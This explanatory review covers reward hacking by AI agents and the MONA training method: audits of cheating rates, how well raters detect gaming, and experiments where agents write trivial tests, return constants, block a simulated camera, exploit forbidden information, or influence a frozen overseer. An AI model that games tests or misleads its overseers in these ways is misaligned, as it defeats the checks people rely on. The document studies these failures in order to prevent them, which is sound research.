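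In 179 runs (13.8%), the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempt to cheat, and in 132 (10.2%) it submitted work that contained a cheat. The defences that the team had built into the tasks caught all 132, so none earned any reward. Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, but these long attempts still used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs at the same task.

A step rater may be able to catch a cheat even when it takes many steps. One agent described its plan in its reasoning as "a bit of a loophole", and a rater who read that would have had good reason to reject the step. The study shows that agents can pursue a cheat through dozens of steps, but nobody asked people to rate those steps, so it doesn't show that people would have approved them.

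In the other 47 suspicious runs, the agent tried something but did not submit a clear cheat. Desai and colleagues point out that when an agent undoes its attempt, the scoring program cannot distinguish the run from an honest failure. An outcome label based on that score does not record the attempt, but a person who reads the steps can see it.

The finding that no cheat earned a reward applies only to cheats the audit detected. If an agent cheated successfully without leaving a trace in the record or setting off an alarm, the audit would have counted the run as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

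### When the record isn't enough

Both step raters and trajectory raters may lack evidence they need. Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task description, the agent's trajectory and the result for each of 40 runs, and asked whether the run involved gaming. Over three trials, the model was right 36.4% of the time. When the team used the majority answer for each run, the model missed 65% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others.

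Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory alone contains too little information for reliable detection. The result suggests this but doesn't prove it. A model with no useful information should be right about half the time on balanced yes-or-no questions. A score well below half could be bad luck, since chance typically shifts the result by about 8 percentage points in a sample of 40. It could also mean that the model misinterpreted evidence in the trajectory. A better model or a careful person might do better with the same trajectory.

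The human annotators' experience supports the same conclusion more strongly. Some agents tried to exploit a weakness that turned out not to affect the scoring. The annotators could settle these cases only because the scoring program's output and the reward records were still available. A transcript shows what the agent tried, but it may not show whether the attempt could or did affect the score.

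Using records from the system that ran and scored the tasks, the BenchShield method was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. It gave no verdict in 12.5% of cases, and Zheng and colleagues tested it on different runs from the 40 they gave to the language model. Comparing its accuracy with the language model's therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra records.

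In two of the gamed runs, the agent never broke the rules on what it could read or change. The evidence of cheating was in the file it submitted and the series of edits that produced it. A reviewer had to compare these with the purpose of the task to recognise the cheat. A rater who checked only whether each action was allowed would have approved both runs, even with a complete record.

### Comparing runs, and a missing experiment

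Comparing several runs can make a cheat easier to notice. If nine agents test four date formats and a tenth tests only one, the tenth run stands out, even if its tests would have seemed reasonable alone. Desai and colleagues cite *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) as evidence that comparing runs improves detection. The method works best when most of the runs contain no cheating. If training has taught the agent to write narrow tests every time, none of the ten runs will stand out.

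No published experiment seems to have had people look for the same gaming both step by step and in whole runs. Zheng's annotators came closest, because they judged whole runs and also marked where each episode began and succeeded, but nobody rated the same runs one step at a time. A fair test would give separate groups of raters the same runs and the same amount of time. One group would rate steps in isolation, another would rate steps after reading the history, and a third would judge whole runs. Some runs would contain a single forbidden action, some a harmful combination of individually acceptable steps, and some no cheating, so that the researchers could also count false alarms. Roth and colleagues' games could supply the forbidden actions, and Farquhar and colleagues' coding task could supply the harmful combinations.

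## Training each action only on its own approval

The date-parser agent gets no extra reward when it writes narrow tests. The reward comes a step later, when narrow code passes them, and ordinary training credits part of it to writing the tests. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes that credit. An overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, and training ignores any reward the agent gets afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent multi-step gaming that the overseer can't detect.

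### Two objectives

Let r(t) be the immediate reward for step t, and let a(t) be the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Each of the two methods trains the agent to maximise a different quantity when choosing the action at step t.

| Method | What the action at step t should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …, up to step H |
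| MONA | r(t) + a(t) |

Ordinary training can also add approval to each step's reward. Under MONA, though, rewards after step t don't count toward the action at step t, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. TAMER had the same form, but Knox and Stone chose it to make learning easier, whereas MONA uses it to restrict what the agent can learn.

To see the effect in the date-parser example, suppose that valid tests earn 0.1 points whatever they cover, γ is 1, and the code earns the same scores as before.

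| Tests | Score for the tests | Best later score for the code | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One format | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Four formats | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The narrow tests earn 0.20 points more than the broad tests under ordinary training, and the two earn the same under MONA. Now suppose the overseer has a vague doubt about the narrow tests and gives them 0.05 instead of 0.10. The narrow tests still earn more under ordinary training, by 0.85 to 0.70, because the penalty is smaller than what the agent gains later. Under MONA, the broad tests now earn more, by 0.10 to 0.05. An overseer's disapproval therefore has to outweigh all the later gains to steer the agent away from an action under ordinary training, but under MONA even slight disapproval can be enough.

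MONA removes the agent's incentive to write narrow tests, but it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting narrow tests that already exist. Under those tests, narrow code still scores 0.80 and general code 0.60.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the quantity that training maximises. Under ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to use each action to control every later state and reward in the run. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the action's immediate effect, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by setting up a later reward. The theorem describes what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how a trained model will behave. It also assumes that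 approval doesn't depend on what happens later in the run.

### Learning to write trivial tests

In the main experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

A second copy of the model scored each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. For a function that adds two numbers, a test expecting −1 plus 2 to equal −1 would get 0.3, because the input is valid but the output is wrong. Coverage did not affect the score. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus the length penalty. The average test score counted for a tenth as much as the code's score.

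Both training methods used these same scores, and the team ran each with ten random seeds. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA did better on tests that the agent never saw, which checked whether the code solved the original problem.

In the transcripts, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests already differed. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string. The ordinary agent's ten tests contained only single words and an empty string, so code that couldn't separate words might have passed them. The MONA agent also tested phrases, single letters and a string containing only a space.

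After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Leaving out that function saves eight characters, or 0.016 points, so the length penalty alone gives the agent only a small reason to cheat on this problem. On harder problems, the agent also avoids the risk of failing by writing trivial tests. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing code that returned a constant.

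Changing the objective so that each action was trained only on its own approval prevented multi-step gaming. Approving or rejecting each step was not enough on its own, since the ordinary agent got the same step scores and still learned to cheat. Both agents tried multi-step gaming during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

MONA's better tests probably came from variety that the original model already had and the agent kept, since the scores did not reward variety. The scores might even have slightly favored less variety, because simple tests are easier to get right. If 5% of an agent's broad tests expect a wrong output and all its simple tests are correct, the broad set scores 0.965 and the simple set scores 1. MONA has no later reward to offset such a difference, so small biases in the approval matter.

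The team also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Without this prompt, the agent given ordinary training still learned the multi-step cheat, while the MONA agent still avoided it but learned nothing new. The judge was a language model throughout, so the experiment shows how the objective affects training for a given set of scores, but it doesn't show how people would score the tests.

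In another experiment, on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training taught the agent to use information it was supposed to ignore, but MONA did not. An auction experiment was inconclusive because two bidding agents ended up bidding to their limits under both methods. The team had expected the agents under ordinary training to agree on who would win each auction at a very low price, and they did try such deals before bidding to their limits.

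### How far ahead the agent may look

A developer can choose to count only the rewards within a horizon of M steps, which is an intermediate option between counting every later reward and counting none. Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera.

An agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can push both in and collect a reward of 1 for each. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.01. If the intended route takes 8 moves and the cheat takes 20, the intended route earns 0.92 and the cheat earns 1.80. But an agent trained to look only ten moves ahead has no reason to prefer the cheat.

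In the experiment, the team simulated approval by calculating how well the intended strategy would do from each position, then added random noise to represent a poor overseer. When approval was good, a fully myopic agent learned the intended behaviour, and cheating became more common as the horizon grew. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating.

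Cheating was harder when the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, so developers could use a longer horizon before cheating appeared. In practice, they won't know how many steps an undiscovered cheat takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

The team also started one version of the agent with a strategy that always cheated. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the cheat in about as many training steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The method can therefore remove a cheat the agent already uses, as well as steer it away from cheats it has not yet found.

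*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from DeepMind's released data for agents trained with neural networks. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no cheating and 99.9% intended behaviour. MONA's result depends on approval calculated from a known correct strategy, which real overseers don't have. Heath therefore replaced the calculated approval with two simple learned classifiers, one predicting the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. The agent's approval was the first prediction minus the second.

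The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks it had trained too little. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes a task also has few chances to cheat, and most of the settings ran only once. Another reason for caution is that a classifier can learn to predict cheating only from examples somebody has already identified, while MONA is most useful for cheats that nobody has identified.

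### When approval depends on the result

An overseer might try to improve approval by checking outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. After the agent's first action, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the result became the approval for that action. Training was still myopic, but the gaming returned. The agent learned to write its first message so that the frozen copy would use the forbidden information and get a better score.

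The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its own later actions, but it could gain by influencing the frozen model. In terms of the theorem, its action now affected later events, which in turn affected the approval that action received. Ignoring later rewards achieves little if the overseer has already included them in the current reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six sources of approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

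| How the overseer decides on approval | How gaming can enter |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | The action looks more helpful than it is |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer misjudges an action or a plan |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor foresees a high score but not that a cheat will produce it |
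| Finishes the task personally and uses the result | The action nudges the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent uses any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Watches the agent's real run and adds up the rewards | The agent uses any cheat that ordinary training can find |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced or carried out themselves.

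Step labels estimated from rollouts belong near the bottom of this table, because they measure how often a run succeeds when a model continues it from a given step. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd's labels among the automatic methods that MONA rules out. Suppose a frozen model continues the date-parser run ten times from each set of tests, and passes the narrow tests nine times and the broad tests six times. The rollout labels are then 0.9 and 0.6, so even a fully myopic agent learns to write narrow tests. Rewarding the change in the chance of success instead leaves the same 0.3 gap.

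The harm this does depends on how the developer checks the results. If hidden tests cover every date format, writing narrow tests no longer makes success more likely and may make it less likely. Mathematics problems with known answers are similar, because a model can't change the answer key. Rollout labels are riskier when the agent can influence the check, for example by writing the tests.

The same reasoning applies to step rewards inferred from comparisons of whole runs. If raters prefer runs whose tests pass, a reward model may learn to score narrow tests highly. Training each step only on that score would keep the horizon short, but the score would still reflect the cheat's later benefit. A developer who wants MONA's protection therefore has to know both how the step scores were produced and how training uses them.

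### Judging before or after the consequences

With *foresight feedback*, a rater judges an action by what they expect it to lead to. With *hindsight feedback*, the rater first sees the actual or simulated outcome. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, using simulated outcomes.

The case for hindsight is strong when an answer looks good but turns out badly. Suppose an agent wrongly tells a customer that a train ticket is refundable. The customer may rate the answer highly on the spot and poorly after the railway refuses the refund. This is single-step gaming, and MONA would not prevent it if the overseer made the same mistake as the customer. Hindsight also helps with the problem that Shani and colleagues raised, since a rater may not see the value of a clarifying question until the user has answered it.

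Hindsight works less well in the date-parser run. Someone who rates the narrow tests after seeing them pass has an extra reason to approve of them, and the agent itself produced that reason. A rater who waited a week and read the users' complaints would be better informed than one who rated the tests before or just after they passed. Waiting is therefore useful when it brings evidence the agent can't easily influence, but risky if the new evidence is mostly shaped by the agent.

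Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight feedback, combined with other methods to counter single-step gaming, will be the safer choice for future models that are more capable than people. One such method is scalable oversight, which gives human judges tools or AI assistance to evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. The argument depends on single-step gaming being easier to catch. That is plausible for a false statement about a ticket, which an assistant can check, but less so for a step whose faults appear only later.

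Developers can also measure consequences without training on them. The held-out tests in the coding experiment measured what the agents had learned without giving them any reward. A developer who repeatedly chose agents by their held-out scores would start training on consequences again, though much more slowly and with far less information about individual actions.

### Approval-directed agents and supervising process

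Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that chooses whichever action its human operator would consider best after reflection. A goal-directed agent instead chooses the action that best achieves a specified goal. If the goal is to make the tests pass, narrow tests are a good choice, but an operator who thought carefully about what users need would not approve of them. Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's proposal as a target similar to the approval used in their own work, and their contribution as making it precise enough for experiments.

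A broader version of the idea came from Ought, a research organisation that applied language models to reasoning tasks. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) distinguishes machine-learning systems that people trust because they have produced good results before from those that people trust because they understand the steps and have reasons to think they will work. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of the second kind of trust. Engineers expected it to deploy correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, although they had not watched many similar telescopes deploy.

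Ought gives the example of an AI adviser for business decisions. If developers train it on profits, it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. They could instead train it to make decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, with AI tools to help the supervisor evaluate them thoroughly. In a mixed version, people choose several options that look about equally good and a model trained on long-term results picks one, so the results only influence choices among options that people already find acceptable.

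The two main arguments for supervising the process are that the results of some tasks, such as policy decisions or forecasts that cover decades, arrive too late to train on, and that in other tasks a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement of the results than to produce good ones. Ought also explains why developers may drift away from process supervision. Almost any system improves on a chosen measure if training adjusts all its parts for that measure, but the parts then stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. Systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing.

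The test-writing experiment shows a small case of this drift. The test-writing step was meant to turn the problem into something a program could check. Once ordinary training adjusted the step to raise the code's score, it no longer did so, although the step's own score stayed acceptable.

Supervising process in this sense requires more than labeling each step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that process supervision often means rewarding each step and then training the agent on the total reward. This teaches the agent to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, so it can still learn to cheat in ways that look respectable.

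### Objections and replies

MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still have written code that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such gaming is often easier to catch than multi-step gaming, as long as each step is small enough to judge. They add that a step should be safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage, but acknowledge that it may be hard to know how small that is for a very capable agent. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it could improve the approval, but it also gives the agent another opportunity to mislead.

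The film-editing experiment by Zhao, Cao and Hu suggests that a myopic objective doesn't prevent padding either. The overseer's approval has to reflect that finishing is sometimes the most useful action.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, for example, would have been hard to learn this way. In theory, MONA need not lose anything: Farquhar and colleagues prove that it finds the best possible strategy if the approval for each action exactly matches how well an optimal agent would do afterward. They also prove that if the approval matches how well an expert would do, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who knew the exact value of every action would already know most of what there is to learn about the task.

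Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (MONA was added to the title in 2025), argues that the drawback would be very large for the most capable systems. The essay criticises a version by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, rather than Ought's. In Karnofsky's version, people occasionally inspect a proposed step before the agent carries it out, and training uses only their judgement of that step. Byrnes accepts that this solves the intended problem, that training could gradually reinforce harmful actions nobody noticed.

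One drawback is that the overseer may lack context. Suppose an agent designing an aircraft proposes to ask a supplier about the temperature used to harden its bolts. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who has not followed the project can't distinguish it from many similar questions that would achieve nothing. Byrnes says that a proper check could take almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point. This is an extreme version of the work that history-aware rating requires for a tool-using agent. Reading 49 earlier steps is a lot of work, but much less than repeating them, so the objection is strongest when the agent's useful knowledge isn't in the record.

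Another problem arises when an agent needs information. Byrnes imagines an agent that proposes to buy a laser-safety standard for $225 because it is unsure of a rule. The overseer can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, so training rewards purchases that seem likely to resolve a doubt, whether or not the doubt exists. The agent will probably waste some money and leave some questions unanswered. Overseers can limit the waste by judging whether the information would be worth having for anyone in the agent's position.

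The coding experiment suggests that these drawbacks matter less when ordinary training rewards cheating. MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training but solved more problems, because much of what ordinary training gained came from cheating. If the developer has a reliable measure of success, there is less cheating to avoid and the loss of unexpected good plans matters more. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor may teach an agent to evade it. For example, an agent that has learned to earn money by sending malicious software may learn to disguise the software instead of stopping if it is penalised whenever a scanner detects it.

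A model trained myopically may still plan ahead. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020 and warned that a model could learn to pursue longer-term aims by itself. Language models that learned to predict one token at a time can already write coherent paragraphs. The team agrees that MONA only removes an incentive and can't guarantee that an agent won't game a task over several steps. An agent could also stumble on a cheat because the steps that set it up, such as writing simple tests, might happen to score well on their own. The team considers this much less dangerous than training that searches for cheats.

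Byrnes gives a reason why myopic training might even encourage longer-term aims. To win approval, the agent has to predict what the overseer thinks an action will lead to, and caring about the actual consequences will usually help with that. Training would then reinforce this concern for consequences as long as it led to approved actions. In an unfamiliar situation, however, the agent's aims might no longer match what the overseer approves of, and a correction might come too late.

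This risk is greater if the agent does a lot of thinking within each step. Karnofsky's version would let the agent think privately for five hours before making a proposal. Training would then reinforce whatever thinking led to approval, including working out how to influence the overseer. Shorter steps with visible reasoning would give the agent less opportunity to do this. Byrnes cautions that the argument assumes an AI that learns more like a human brain does, and that it may not apply to language models.
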